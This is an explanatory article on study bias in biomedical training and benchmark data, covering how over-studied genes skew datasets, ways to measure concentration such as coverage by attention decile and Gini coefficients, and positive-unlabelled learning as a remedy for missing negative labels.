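# Sampling bias toward well-studied examples in training and benchmark data

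## What study bias is and how it enters a dataset

Study bias is the over-representation in a dataset of cases that have received much research or public attention. It arises when people build a dataset from what others have already examined, such as genes that laboratories have worked on for decades, software projects with many users, or incidents that reached the news. Developers usually test a model on a held-out part of the same dataset, so well-studied cases dominate both training and testing, even though users often want the model for cases that have been studied less.

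In biology, developers acknowledge study bias fairly openly. *SoftGene* (2026) presents a model that writes functional descriptions for groups of genes, and lists as one limitation that its training and test resources favour well-studied genes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a systematic review, says that the large public databases behind general-purpose biological models favour well-studied organisms, medically important human genes and well-funded fields.

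### Terms, and some neighbouring problems

The target population is all the cases on which a model should work, studied or not. The sampling frame is the list from which the dataset's builder drew cases. Attention is how much people have studied or reported a case, regardless of its importance, and an attention measure is a count used as a proxy for it, such as publications, database submissions or page views. Study bias means that famous cases make up a larger share of the dataset (*w*<sub>D</sub>) than of the target population (*w*<sub>P</sub>).

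Measuring the bias requires first defining the target population, and the choice is not obvious. "Human genes" may mean only the 19,000 or 20,000 genes that code for proteins. But Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, built a test for language models from more than 190,000 human gene entries, which include predicted genes with placeholder names and little literature. A dataset of well-known protein-coding genes is somewhat skewed relative to the smaller population and extremely skewed relative to the larger one.

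Biologists who map which proteins bind to one another use the term "study bias". *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* distinguishes study bias, which comes from researchers choosing to test proteins that interest them, from technical bias, which comes from the limits of the experimental method. For example, one common technique has a technical bias toward detecting interactions between abundant proteins, and it would tend to do so even if laboratories had tested every protein equally often. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, link study bias to the shape of protein interaction networks, in which a few proteins have very many recorded partners and most have few.

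Study bias often occurs alongside other data problems, and the usual fixes for those problems don't remove it. One such problem is class imbalance, where one label greatly outnumbers another. A builder can balance the classes perfectly, with 500 disease genes and 500 genes that have no such role, and still have taken all thousand from the most studied tenth of the genome. Another is label noise, where some recorded labels are wrong. Study bias can be severe even when every label is correct. A third is contamination, where test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. Well-studied items are more likely to have leaked in this way, so contamination and study bias tend to coincide. But even without contamination, a model can get an inflated score if the test contains mostly well-studied cases and those happen to be easier.

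### Why researchers keep returning to the same genes

Human genes are a good example because biologists have a nearly complete list of the protein-coding ones and can count those they have neglected. Earlier work had observed that most research concentrates on about 2,000 of some 19,000 genes. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues set out to explain this in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018). They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene and trained a model to predict its number of publications. On genes held out of training, the predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Using only 15 features gave 0.61.

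Those fifteen are mostly mundane properties, such as the length of the gene, the charge of its protein, how well the protein mixes with water, and how abundant the gene's product is in common tissues and cell lines. Stoeger and colleagues argue that such properties made some genes easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, and that research then stayed with those genes. Consistent with this, the 16% of genes that had appeared in a publication by 1991 account for 49% of the literature of 2015. Adding the year of a gene's first publication raised the model's correlation to 0.75, and adding the number of publications on the matching genes in other species raised it to 0.87.

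Some genes are studied more than others partly because they matter more. Stoeger and colleagues report that the most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to tolerate damage badly or to have turned up in genetic studies of human traits. But the same groups differ about 13-fold in the attention they receive, so importance by these measures falls well short of explaining the gap. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, compared publications linking genes to 104 diseases and other conditions with pooled measurements of gene activity from over 41,000 patients. They found no detectable correlation (−0.003) between the number of papers on a gene–disease pair and the strength of the activity evidence. Gene activity is only one kind of evidence, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs, such as BRCA1 and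 breast cancer, are heavily published for good reasons that activity data would miss.

Over-representing well-studied genes in a dataset matters, even if they deserved the attention, because they differ from little-studied genes in ways a model would pick up. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-published genes with a random sample from below rank 10,000. The less-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, to tolerate changes in their proteins somewhat better, and to be active in fewer tissues. Their median tissue-averaged activity was about a quarter of that of the top 500 (5.5 against 21.1 in standardised units). The two groups overlap a good deal on these measures.

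The pattern also extends beyond humans. *Mining Two Decades of Soybean Genomics Literature Using Rule-Based Text Mining* reports that most soybean genes appear in no more than two abstracts, while a small group appears repeatedly.

Funders have tried to counter this. In *Far away from the lamppost* (2018), Oprea, Jan and colleagues accepted that research stays concentrated but objected that Stoeger and colleagues had left out several large programmes on neglected genes. One of them, a consortium that breeds mice with a single gene disabled, had already investigated 47% of the 500 promising but neglected genes on Stoeger and colleagues' list. In *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues welcomed the programmes but doubted that they were enough, since some 18,000 genes lay outside both their own list and the main American programme. They added that half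 the money from grants meant for exploratory work still went to the 5% of genes already studied most. Eight years later, Eswaran and colleagues still find that a small set of genes dominates the literature. Stoeger and colleagues had also found that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, yet data that could support experiments already existed for 83% of those. A sampling frame built from the literature may well miss existing information on neglected genes.

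### Where obscure cases drop out

Some genes never get tested, for practical reasons. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (2026) points out that laboratories often choose which proteins to study based on whether they can get the tools, such as an antibody that binds to the protein. Genome-wide experiments ought to remove this obstacle because they examine nearly every gene at once.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, counted how many of the "hit" genes found in published experiments were named in the articles' titles or abstracts. They took the hits from public repositories and covered four kinds of experiment. CRISPR screens disable genes across the genome and look for changes in the cells. Transcriptomics measures the activity of all genes at once. Affinity purification pulls one protein out of a cell and identifies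 what is bound to it. Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants associated with a trait across many people.

| Method | Studies | Hit genes | Hits named in title or abstract | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 0.19% |
| Transcriptomics | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 0.88% |
| Affinity purification | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 3.93% |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 39.6% |

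The 9,268 CRISPR hits had previously been studied about as much as protein-coding genes in general, so the experiments themselves showed no strong preference for well-studied genes. The 18 hits named in titles and abstracts were much better studied (p = 0.0033). Transcriptomics showed the same pattern with far more data (p = 1.4 × 10<sup>−61</sup>). Later articles citing these experiments mostly repeated the original choice of genes. Richardson and colleagues conclude that obscure genes are dropped between the end of the experiment and the write-up. Association studies are a partial exception, because their typical hit was already better studied than 75% of genes before the write-up.

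A journal reviewer objected that an abstract has no room for thousands of genes, and that authors might name a familiar gene just to show that their experiment had worked. In their response, Richardson and colleagues agreed that space was limited, added this to the study's limitations, and narrowed their wording to say that the genes are lost "to titles and abstracts". They also reran the comparison with one randomly chosen gene per title or abstract, and the preference for well-studied genes remained.

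That reply seems adequate on the main point, since lack of space explains why an abstract names so few genes but not why those few are famous. The suggestion that familiar genes serve as a check on the experiment is harder to dismiss. *Human genes*, a commentary on the 2018 work by Stoeger and colleagues, describes the same habit in conference slides, where a speaker picks a few well-known names out of an unreadable network. If this habit accounts for much of the effect, authors may have examined the obscure hits but left them out of the abstract. Richardson and colleagues say they cannot tell which step between experiment and article is responsible.

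The CRISPR row is the most striking but has the weakest support. It is based on 18 genes, and when the team measured attention by literature from before 2003, the result held for the other three methods but not for CRISPR. The selection of studies probably makes the shares in the table too high, because *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* counted only studies that named at least one hit in the title or abstract and so left out screens that named none.

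A dataset built from the deposited results of those 15 screens would include 9,268 genes, while one built by mining the abstracts would include 18.

Many dataset builders start from a curated database, which inherits the literature's bias toward well-studied examples. Haynes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in such databases, of which the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, is typical. Curators record gene functions that published experiments support. A researcher with a long list of hits then runs it through software that matches genes to catalogue entries and leaves out any gene without one. The researcher studies the remaining genes and publishes the results, and curators add more entries for genes that already had some. Between 2001 and 2017, annotations became more unevenly distributed across human genes, and in simulations the growth looked most like a process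 in which richly annotated genes gain more than their initial share.

When the builder then cleans the data, routine filters such as dropping incomplete rows can discard little-studied cases at a higher rate than well-studied ones. In the 2018 study, 33% of protein-coding genes with an official name lacked at least one of the 430 features, and these genes had fewer publications. Stoeger and colleagues fitted their main model to the 12,948 genes with complete data. Eswaran and colleagues had the same problem with a test for evolutionary adaptation that required reliable comparisons between species. Usable data existed for 409 of the 500 most-published genes but only 256 of the 500 from the less-studied sample, which itself included only genes with at least ten publications.

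### When the bias does harm

Take an invented model that is right on 95% of famous cases and 70% of obscure ones. Its benchmark consists of 80% famous cases, so it reports

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

In the target population only 10% of cases are famous, and there the model gets

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 70% = 72.5%.

The model's error rate in the population is nearly three times its error rate on the benchmark. A bigger benchmark with the same composition would not fix this. With 10,000 items, the statistical uncertainty around the 90% shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points, but the figure is still 17.5 points too high for the population. The benchmark can also rank models wrongly. A second model that gets 85% on famous and obscure cases alike would score five points lower than the first on the benchmark but 12.5 points higher in the population.

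The gap between the two figures is a product:

(*w*<sub>D</sub> − *w*<sub>P</sub>) × (accuracy on famous cases − accuracy on obscure cases) = 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175.

Study bias distorts a benchmark's average score only if the benchmark has the wrong mix of well-studied and obscure cases and the model performs differently on the two. In practice, performance often does differ. In preliminary trials for their gene benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that the performance of language models varied markedly with how much research attention a gene had received.

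The relation between features and label can depend on how well studied the examples are. Suppose a model learns from well-studied disease genes that such genes are active in many tissues. If undiscovered disease genes work mainly in a single tissue, as the data on neglected genes make plausible, the model will rank them low because of it.

How much a gene has been studied also correlates with its label. A gene gets a disease label only after somebody has tested it, so genes with many papers collect more such labels. Eswaran and colleagues warn that this affects curated disease databases even after links that software extracted from publications are removed. A model can then do well by using signs that a gene is well studied, such as a long list of known binding partners. Among genes that nobody has studied, both true and false candidates lack those signs, so the model cannot use them to tell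 the candidates apart.

Either fault makes the model worse on obscure cases, but whether anyone notices depends on the test. The hypothetical model above would score 90% on a test that shares the bias of its training data, and it would be released with that score. The same model would score 72.5% on a test that matches the target population, which would show the developer the problem.

In some cases, a lopsided sample does no damage. A model that estimates a protein's weight from its sequence can learn from well-studied proteins alone, because they contain all the common building blocks, which weigh the same in obscure proteins. This works only if the same relation holds everywhere and the model has actually learned it. Even when the relation does hold everywhere, a model may instead fit a rough substitute that works only in the range its training cases cover.

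*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) reviews models that predict gene activity from DNA sequence. According to the review, a model that learned the physical rules of gene regulation should in principle work on new sequences, but the training data cover a narrow and skewed part of the possible range. When researchers fine-tuned these sequence-based models on individual people's genomes, predictions improved for the genes and people in the data but transferred poorly to others.

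## Measuring how concentrated a dataset is

A builder can check a dataset for study bias before training any model on it. The builder writes down the target population, chooses a measure of how much attention a case has received, finds its value for every case in the population, and then compares the dataset with the population at each level of attention. The choice of population can change the result more than any later choice.

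### From the population to a list of counts

*FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that curate knowledge about fruit fly genes, describes its gene selection in enough detail to serve as an example. Of the fly's about 17,000 protein-coding genes, the builders kept the 3,999 with an expert-written summary in the main fly database. Of those, 3,446 had at least ten full-text papers in the builders' collection, and for 314 of these, the papers supported at least one answer in each of two tasks. The builders ranked the 314 genes by their number of supported answers and took the top 100.

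Those steps make sense for testing whether an agent can extract facts from papers, since there is nothing to extract for a gene without papers. But the final 100 are 0.6% of the fly's genes, and the builders favoured well-documented genes at every stage. Anyone who plans to run such an agent on the whole genome should compare the benchmark with all 17,000 genes, not with the 314 that passed the filters.

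The attention measure needs a value for every case in the population, including those absent from the dataset. For genes, this is usually the number of papers that a public database links to each gene, although for a language model the frequency of a name in the training text may be more relevant. Matching papers to genes is error-prone because a gene may have several names and two genes may share one. The test set in *Affinage* (2026), which presents a system for writing gene descriptions from the literature, includes such "alias collisions" as one type of failure. Some gene names are also ordinary English words, so the text mining in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* relies partly on a list of blocked names.

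Stable database identifiers avoid many of these errors. The builder should also record "no match found" separately from "no papers", because otherwise a gene that failed to match looks like an obscure one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When gene summaries reveal the answers* that even a correct count of zero means only that the database has no qualifying link, and such links can be incomplete.

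### Coverage, top share and the Gini coefficient

The builder uses these counts to rank the population by attention and divide it into ten equal groups, or deciles. For each decile, the report on the dataset should give the fraction of the decile's cases that appear in the dataset and the share of the dataset's examples that those cases supply. A random sample would take about a tenth of its cases from each decile. If the top decile supplies 80% of a benchmark, famous cases have eight times the weight in the benchmark that they have in the population.

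Deciles become less reliable toward the bottom of the ranking. Eswaran and colleagues found that more and more genes there share the same publication count, so the border between two low deciles may arbitrarily separate genes with equal counts. Fixed thresholds avoid this, but studies set them very differently. Wu and colleagues focus on genes with at most ten linked papers, while *Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity* calls a gene underexplored if fewer than 200 papers name it in the title or abstract.

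Wu and colleagues' own benchmark tests predictions of gene function against the Gene Ontology, so it can score only genes that have at least one suitable annotation there. Of the 7,120 genes with at most ten linked papers, 4,878 (69%) qualify, compared with 11,823 (97%) of the other 12,136. When Wu and colleagues accept only experimental annotations, the number of scorable genes with no linked papers falls from 568 to 41.

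The share of the data that comes from the most common cases is easier to communicate. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* (Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 95% of life-science publications concern about 5,000 human proteins.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, condenses the whole distribution into one number. It is 0 if every case has the same number of examples and approaches 1 if a single case has them all. For *n* cases, where case *i* has *x*<sub>i</sub> examples,

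*G* = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*n* Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose a dataset covers ten genes, one with 91 examples and nine with one each. The first gene's count differs from each of the others by 90, and the double sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 9 × 90 = 1,620. The denominator is 2 × 10 × 100 = 2,000, so *G* = 0.81.

If the target population also contains 90 genes for which the dataset has no examples, the numerator becomes 19,620 and the denominator 20,000, so *G* = 0.98. The dataset is the same, and the first figure was lower only because it left out those 90 genes.

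A simple formula converts one figure into the other. If *c* is the fraction of the population with at least one example, then

*G*<sub>all</sub> = 1 − *c* (1 − *G*<sub>present</sub>).

In the example, 1 − 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.981.

The conversion can reverse a trend. Haynes and colleagues found growing inequality in the Gene Ontology, but they included only genes with at least one annotation. The last two columns below instead use all 20,698 entries in their list of human protein-coding genes as the population in both years.

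| Year | Annotated genes | Gini, annotated genes only | Coverage | Gini, all genes (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9,664 | 0.25 | 47% | 0.65 |
| 2017 | 17,314 | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |

The converted figures are approximate, since they assume that the gene counts and the coefficients refer to the same annotations. Inequality across the whole genome appears to have fallen, because thousands of genes went from no annotations to a few. These newly annotated genes tend to raise the coefficient among annotated genes, since they have so few annotations. A training set limited to annotated genes is therefore more unequal than it would have been in 2001, even though annotations now cover more of the genome. Haynes and colleagues also tried seven other measures of inequality, and all of them rose, so which genes were counted mattered more here than which formula was used.

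The Gini coefficient also can't show whether a dataset favors well-studied cases, even when the calculation includes the cases the dataset leaves out. A benchmark with one question on each of 500 genes, for example, has a Gini of 0 among the genes it includes and 0.975 across a population of 20,000. Neither figure depends on whether the builder picked the 500 at random or took the 500 with the most papers. Detecting a bias toward well-studied cases requires comparing the dataset with an outside measure of attention.

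### Knowledge and interest across human proteins

In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) calculated Gini coefficients for human proteins for each year from 2013 to 2022. They separated "knowledge", what the Gene Ontology records about a protein's function, from "interest", how much people write about the protein.

The study measured how much is known about each protein in three ways, using only annotations with experimental evidence. The term count is the number of most specific terms attached to a protein, including repeats. The unique term count counts each term once. Information content gives more weight to rare terms. The Gene Ontology arranges its terms in a hierarchy, and each term adds log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability that a protein has the term given that it has the terms directly above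 it. A protein's information content is the sum over its terms and all the terms above them. "Protein binding" is so common that a protein with no other molecular function annotation scores only 0.15 bits.

For interest, Phan and colleagues used a unit called the full publication equivalent. Each paper has a total weight of one, which the method divides among the proteins it mentions:

*f*<sub>x</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> *n*<sub>xd</sub> / *n*<sub>d</sub>,

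where *n*<sub>xd</sub> is the number of times paper *d* mentions protein *x*, and *n*<sub>d</sub> is the number of times it mentions any protein. A paper that mentions one protein nine times and another once adds 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The reason for dividing the weight, according to *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, is that a paper may mention several proteins without being equally relevant to all of them.

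The Gini coefficient for knowledge was between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the measure and the branch of the Gene Ontology, and did not fall notably over the decade. The coefficient for interest was much higher, at 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. By 2022, proteins had a mean of 277 publication equivalents and a median of 34.

These two sets of figures describe different populations, because Phan and colleagues left proteins without annotations out of the knowledge calculation but included many of them in the interest calculation. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. For molecular function, 7,831 proteins had annotations by 2013 and another 6,800 gained their first afterwards, a total of roughly 14,600 out of about 20,000. Adjusting the information content coefficient of 0.6 for that coverage raises it to about 0.7, still well below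 0.85.

Newly annotated proteins also affect the trend. Among proteins that already had annotations by 2013, the coefficient for information on molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Among all annotated proteins, it stayed near 0.6 because new proteins kept being added with "protein binding" as their only entry. The other two branches, which cover biological processes and locations in the cell, showed almost no such difference.

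The proteins with the most publication equivalents in 2013 mostly gained the most by 2022. The rank correlation between a protein's 2013 total and its later gain was 0.94. The gap between heavily and lightly studied proteins did not keep widening in relative terms, however. The median protein's total grew 2.5-fold and the mean 1.9-fold, which fits the slight fall in the Gini coefficient.

Interest in a protein correlated only weakly with gains in knowledge about it (0.11 for molecular function and 0.05 for biological processes). Even within 2022, the correlation between interest and information content was only 0.17 to 0.42, depending on the branch. A dataset that looks balanced by annotations may therefore be skewed by publications, so builders need to state which measure they report.

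### Breaking down a model's results by attention

The same counts can show where a model works. Brechtmann and colleagues used them to investigate why some gene embeddings did well on one kind of test but lost their advantage on another. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a gene for a predictor. Their Omics embedding came from data that cover nearly all genes: gene activity across tissues, screens for genes that cancer cells need, and protein sequences. Another embedding came from STRING, a network of protein associations drawn partly from text mining and curated databases, and a third used STRING without those two sources. They also tested PoPS, a much larger set of features that combines gene activity with curated pathways and protein interactions.

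On six curated lists of disease genes, STRING and PoPS generally outperformed the embeddings that used only experimental data. But almost no gene on those lists had fewer than 15 publications. Brechtmann and colleagues divided the protein-coding genes into five equal groups by number of publications, so about a fifth of the genes on an unbiased list would have come from each group.

Brechtmann and colleagues then used genome-wide association studies of 22 blood traits, which score each gene by how strongly common variants in it are associated with the trait. These scores don't depend on a curator's choice of genes. They trained the predictor on all chromosomes but one, predicted the scores on the remaining one, and measured how much variation the embedding explained beyond simple properties such as gene size. STRING lost its lead on this test. Over all genes, PoPS did best, and STRING was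 not significantly worse than Omics.

STRING and Omics differed when Brechtmann and colleagues calculated the result separately for the five publication groups. Both STRING embeddings did worse on genes with fewer publications, and they generally did worse than Omics on genes with fewer than 50. Omics showed no significant dependence on publication count (p = 0.22). Removing text mining and curated databases from STRING did not solve the problem, as that version had almost no predictive power for genes with fewer than 15 publications. The researchers suggest that its remaining evidence often comes from studies of single genes, which would make it biased even without literature as direct input.

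The evidence is limited because all the models explained only a few percent of the variation, and the embeddings differed in their algorithms as well as their data. Some of the success on famous genes may also be due to leakage. For example, STRING links two genes partly because of a 2008 association study of triglycerides, and the embedding is then tested on predicting the results of a newer study of the same trait.

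Wu and colleagues give an example where the average hides much of an effect. They tested a model that reads short gene summaries from NCBI Gene, a public database. Software had generated some of the summaries from Gene Ontology annotations, which the model then had to predict. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a function recorded for a gene above one not recorded for it. Chance is 0.5. The baseline ignores the gene and ranks functions by how common they are in the training data.

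| Linked papers | Genes scored | All summaries | Generated summaries removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 568 | 0.962 | 0.935 | 0.861 |
| 1–10 | 4,310 | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| 11–100 | 8,130 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.793 |
| 101–1,000 | 3,279 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Over 1,000 | 414 | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.768 |
| All | 16,701 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.796 |

Removing the generated summaries lowered the score by 0.034 overall, but by 0.078 for genes with one to ten papers. Without the summaries, the model beat the baseline in that group by only 0.011.

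In the column for all summaries, the model scores highest on genes nobody has written about, but so does the baseline, because many of those genes have only broad, common annotations that are easy to guess. A breakdown by attention therefore needs a baseline for each group, and comparing the model with that baseline is safer than comparing raw scores between groups.

The model's scores are provisional, because the scoring code mishandled ties and the original predictions are no longer available for rescoring. The size of the effect also depends on the predictor. The table uses a linear predictor; with a small neural network, the loss for genes with one to ten papers was 0.033.

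### Faults in the attention measures

Publication counts include papers that use a protein without investigating it. Albumin, insulin, C-reactive protein and interleukin-6 appear in many clinical reports because doctors measure them or laboratories use them in tests. Phan and colleagues removed 109 such biomarkers from their analysis, along with CD4 and TNF, which each had more than 70,000 publication equivalents. But removing markers can also exclude proteins that are heavily studied in their own right, such as TNF, which ranks fourth among all human proteins for information on biological processes. Eswaran and colleagues kept TNF in their ranking but warned that reuse as a reference marker may inflate the counts of genes such as TP53. Reporting coverage with and without the markers would show whether removing them changes the result.

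Raw counts also overweight papers that list many genes. A paper that reports 1,000 genes adds a full publication to each of them, including genes the authors never discuss. Publication equivalents divide each paper's weight among its genes, while Wu and colleagues ignore any paper linked to more than 20 human genes. Counting only genes named in titles and abstracts avoids most long lists, but it misses obscure genes that authors leave out of abstracts, as Richardson and colleagues documented.

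Repeated and vague terms inflate annotation counts. The protein huntingtin has 1,052 experimental annotations for molecular function, more than any other human protein. About 900 of them come from large-scale experiments and together carry only 5 bits of information, because most repeat "protein binding" with a different partner. TP53 has roughly 500 such entries. Counting unique terms removes the repeats, and measuring information content also gives less weight to vague terms. Counts from GeneRIF, a collection of short notes on gene function, have a related problem because notes and papers do not correspond one to one. *FLAGS, frequently mutated genes in public exomes* therefore counts the papers behind the notes.

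Annotations also lag behind research. Phan and colleagues found a median delay of four years between a paper and the annotation drawn from it, and a quarter of annotations took ten years or more. A burst of annotations may reflect a curation project as much as new research. For example, the information recorded on the molecular function of PARK7, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, increased sixfold between 2013 and 2014. Phan and colleagues attribute this partly to an initiative that funded both research and annotation.

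Finally, the date of the count matters because a gene may attract papers as a result of appearing on a disease list. A later count can then make it look as though the curators picked better-known genes than they did. Brechtmann and colleagues downloaded their publication counts in September 2022, but their epilepsy list dates from 2017, so some of the papers that put its genes above the 15-publication mark may have come after the list. Wu and colleagues approximated attention at the start of 2023 by counting only papers with PubMed identifiers below 36,594,000, since these numbers roughly follow the date of entry.

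For broad groups, a late count probably does little harm, because interest in 2013 strongly predicted the gains that followed. The likely exceptions are genes that became popular because of the discovery the dataset records. A late count would classify them as well studied even if they were obscure when first tested.

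## Labelling cases that nobody has studied

Most databases list what people have found and leave out what they looked for without success. Someone building a dataset that needs negative examples therefore often labels every case without a positive record as negative. Some of those cases are true positives that nobody has tested.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the problem for TCDB, a database of membrane transport proteins. A biologist who was asked for examples of proteins that don't belong in it could only answer "all other proteins". Elkan and Noto's unlabelled set was a random sample of 4,906 records from a general protein database that weren't already in TCDB. A manual check found that 348 of them, about 7%, belonged there.

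Other fields have the same gap. A medical record lists the diseases a doctor diagnosed, and the patient may have others. Ecologists record where they saw a species, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that the remaining locations are unlabelled, because the species may live there unobserved.

### How the labelling propensity enters the labels

Suppose that nobody ever records a negative case as positive. A case with features *x* then has a positive record only if it is a true positive and somebody has found and recorded it:

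P(recorded positive | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · P(true positive | *x*).

Here *e*(*x*) is the labelling propensity, the probability that a true positive with these features has a record.

Elkan and Noto worked out the case where *e* is the same constant *c* for all positives. A model trained to separate recorded from unrecorded cases then estimates *c* times the probability that a case is positive, so the builder can divide its output by *c* to get that probability. For ranking, the builder can skip the division, because it doesn't change the order. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging the model's output over recorded positives held out of training. This works if the features leave no doubt that those cases are positive, because the output for a case that is certain to be positive should equal *c*.

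On the TCDB data, the estimates of *c* came within 0.15% of the true value, 0.876. The corrected model reached an AUROC of 0.9895, against 0.9912 for a model trained on the true labels. But the conditions were favourable, because TCDB already contained 88% of the positives in the experiment, and those known proteins also made up 88% of the positives in the test.

The correction fails when *e* rises with attention. Take an invented set of 1,000 genes:

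| | Genes | True positives | Recorded positives | Propensity | True rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 40% | 36% |
| Obscure | 900 | 180 | 18 | 0.10 | 20% | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 54 | 0.245 | 22% | 5.4% |

Famous genes are truly positive twice as often as obscure ones but are labelled positive 18 times as often. Dividing both recorded rates by the overall propensity of 0.245 leaves the 18-to-1 ratio unchanged and gives the famous genes an impossible positive rate of 147%. A corrected probability well above 1 is a sign that *e* is not constant, but this sign does not always appear. If only 10 of the famous genes were true positives and 9 had records, the same correction, using the recalculated overall propensity, would give them a plausible rate of 63%, although the true rate would be 10%.

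Missing labels also distort the test. The next table compares a perfect classifier with a predictor that just flags every famous gene. It gives their scores on the original 1,000 genes, first against the records and then against the truth.

| Predictor | Scored against | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | Records | 24.5% | 100% | 0.91 |
| Perfect classifier | Truth | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
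| Flags every famous gene | Records | 36% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Flags every famous gene | Truth | 40% | 18% | 0.55 |

The perfect classifier flags 220 genes, of which 54 have records, so its measured precision is 54/220 = 24.5%. The other 166 count as false alarms, although they are the discoveries the builder wanted. The crude rule gets higher precision and a respectable AUROC while missing 82% of the true positives. The rule's measured recall is also too high, because 36 of the 54 recorded positives are famous but only 40 of the 220 true positives are.

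### The Gene Ontology as a real case

Gaudet and Dessimoz (2016), in *Gene Ontology*, explain that users should read the catalogue under an "open world" assumption, where a missing annotation is no evidence that a gene lacks the function. If a gene has no annotation, no curator has reviewed its literature. If a curator has reviewed it and found nothing, the gene gets an annotation to the most general term with the code ND, for "no biological data". A dataset builder can therefore separate genes that nobody has reviewed from genes with nothing known about them, but neither group provides negative examples.

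Curators can record an explicit negative by attaching the qualifier NOT to an annotation when there is evidence that a gene product lacks a function. In 2016, these made up less than 1% of the experimental annotations in UniProt's Gene Ontology collection. Gaudet and Dessimoz say there are so few because negative results are hard to publish and hard to establish. An experiment may fail only because the conditions were wrong. The plant protein ARR2, for example, has both a positive and a negative annotation for the response to ethylene. One team saw a weaker response in seedlings with a disabled ARR2 gene. Another saw no difference, even with the same mutant, and suggested that the growth medium might explain the disagreement.

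The few negatives are also unrepresentative. Curators mostly use NOT when they would have expected a protein to have the function, as with STRADA, which looks like a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules) but does not act as one. A model trained only on such negatives would learn to tell kinases from near-kinases and might do badly on ordinary proteins. The NOT qualifier is also easy to mishandle. Software that ignores it turns a negative into a positive. It also applies to the more specific terms below the annotated term, whereas a positive annotation applies to all the more general terms above.

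It is less clear how much missing labels matter for comparing methods. *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's* (Makrodimitris, van Ham and Reinders, 2020) cites earlier work in which missing annotations in the test set had no dramatic effect on the ranking of methods. But it also cites a study in which ignoring negative annotations made evaluations misleading, and Gaudet and Dessimoz report a 2013 simulation in which missing negative labels could strongly affect the rankings that different metrics produced. The ranking probably stays the same if missing labels hurt all methods about equally, but it may change if one method favours famous genes more than another. The two invented predictors, for example, change places on precision but keep their order on AUROC.

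Makrodimitris and colleagues suspected that the effect on training was larger, but as of 2020 nobody had measured it systematically. Gaudet and Dessimoz suggest gauging the influence of gaps by deleting some of the known annotations and repeating the analysis, or by repeating it on successive releases of the database. Deleting annotations at random simulates a database in which every true annotation is equally likely to be recorded, so a builder worried about study bias should delete a larger share from little-studied genes.

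### Leaving unlabelled cases out

The simplest remedy is to train and evaluate models only on cases that somebody has tested, whether the result was positive or negative. This avoids false negative labels, but it requires that tested and untested cases with the same features are equally likely to be positive. Researchers break this condition whenever they pick candidates on a hunch that the features do not capture. Suppose that biologists tested 30 of the 900 obscure genes because they looked promising, and confirmed 18. The tested genes would have a positive rate of 60%, three times the true rate for obscure genes.

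Unreported negative results make the problem worse. A dataset built only from the explicit experimental annotations in the 2016 Gene Ontology collection would have had more than 99 positives for every negative. A model trained on such data tends to label an implausibly large share of the unlabelled cases as positive. Its score on held-out tested cases does not reveal this failure, because those cases were selected in the same way.

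### Positive-unlabelled learning with an estimated propensity

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on recorded positives and unlabelled cases, without treating the unlabelled cases as known negatives. Many of its methods assume that every positive case has the same probability *e*, called the propensity, of being labelled. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still calls this a standard assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) instead lets the propensity depend on the case's features.

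A recorded positive with propensity *e* stands for 1/*e* true positives on average, so their method counts it twice, once as a positive with weight 1/*e* and once as a negative with weight 1 − 1/*e*, which is zero or below. Unlabelled cases count as negatives with weight 1. Each of the 18 recorded obscure genes in the example has a propensity of 0.1, so it gets a weight of 10 as a positive and −9 as a negative. This gives the correct totals of 18 × 10 = 180 positives and 882 − 18 × 9 = 720 negatives.

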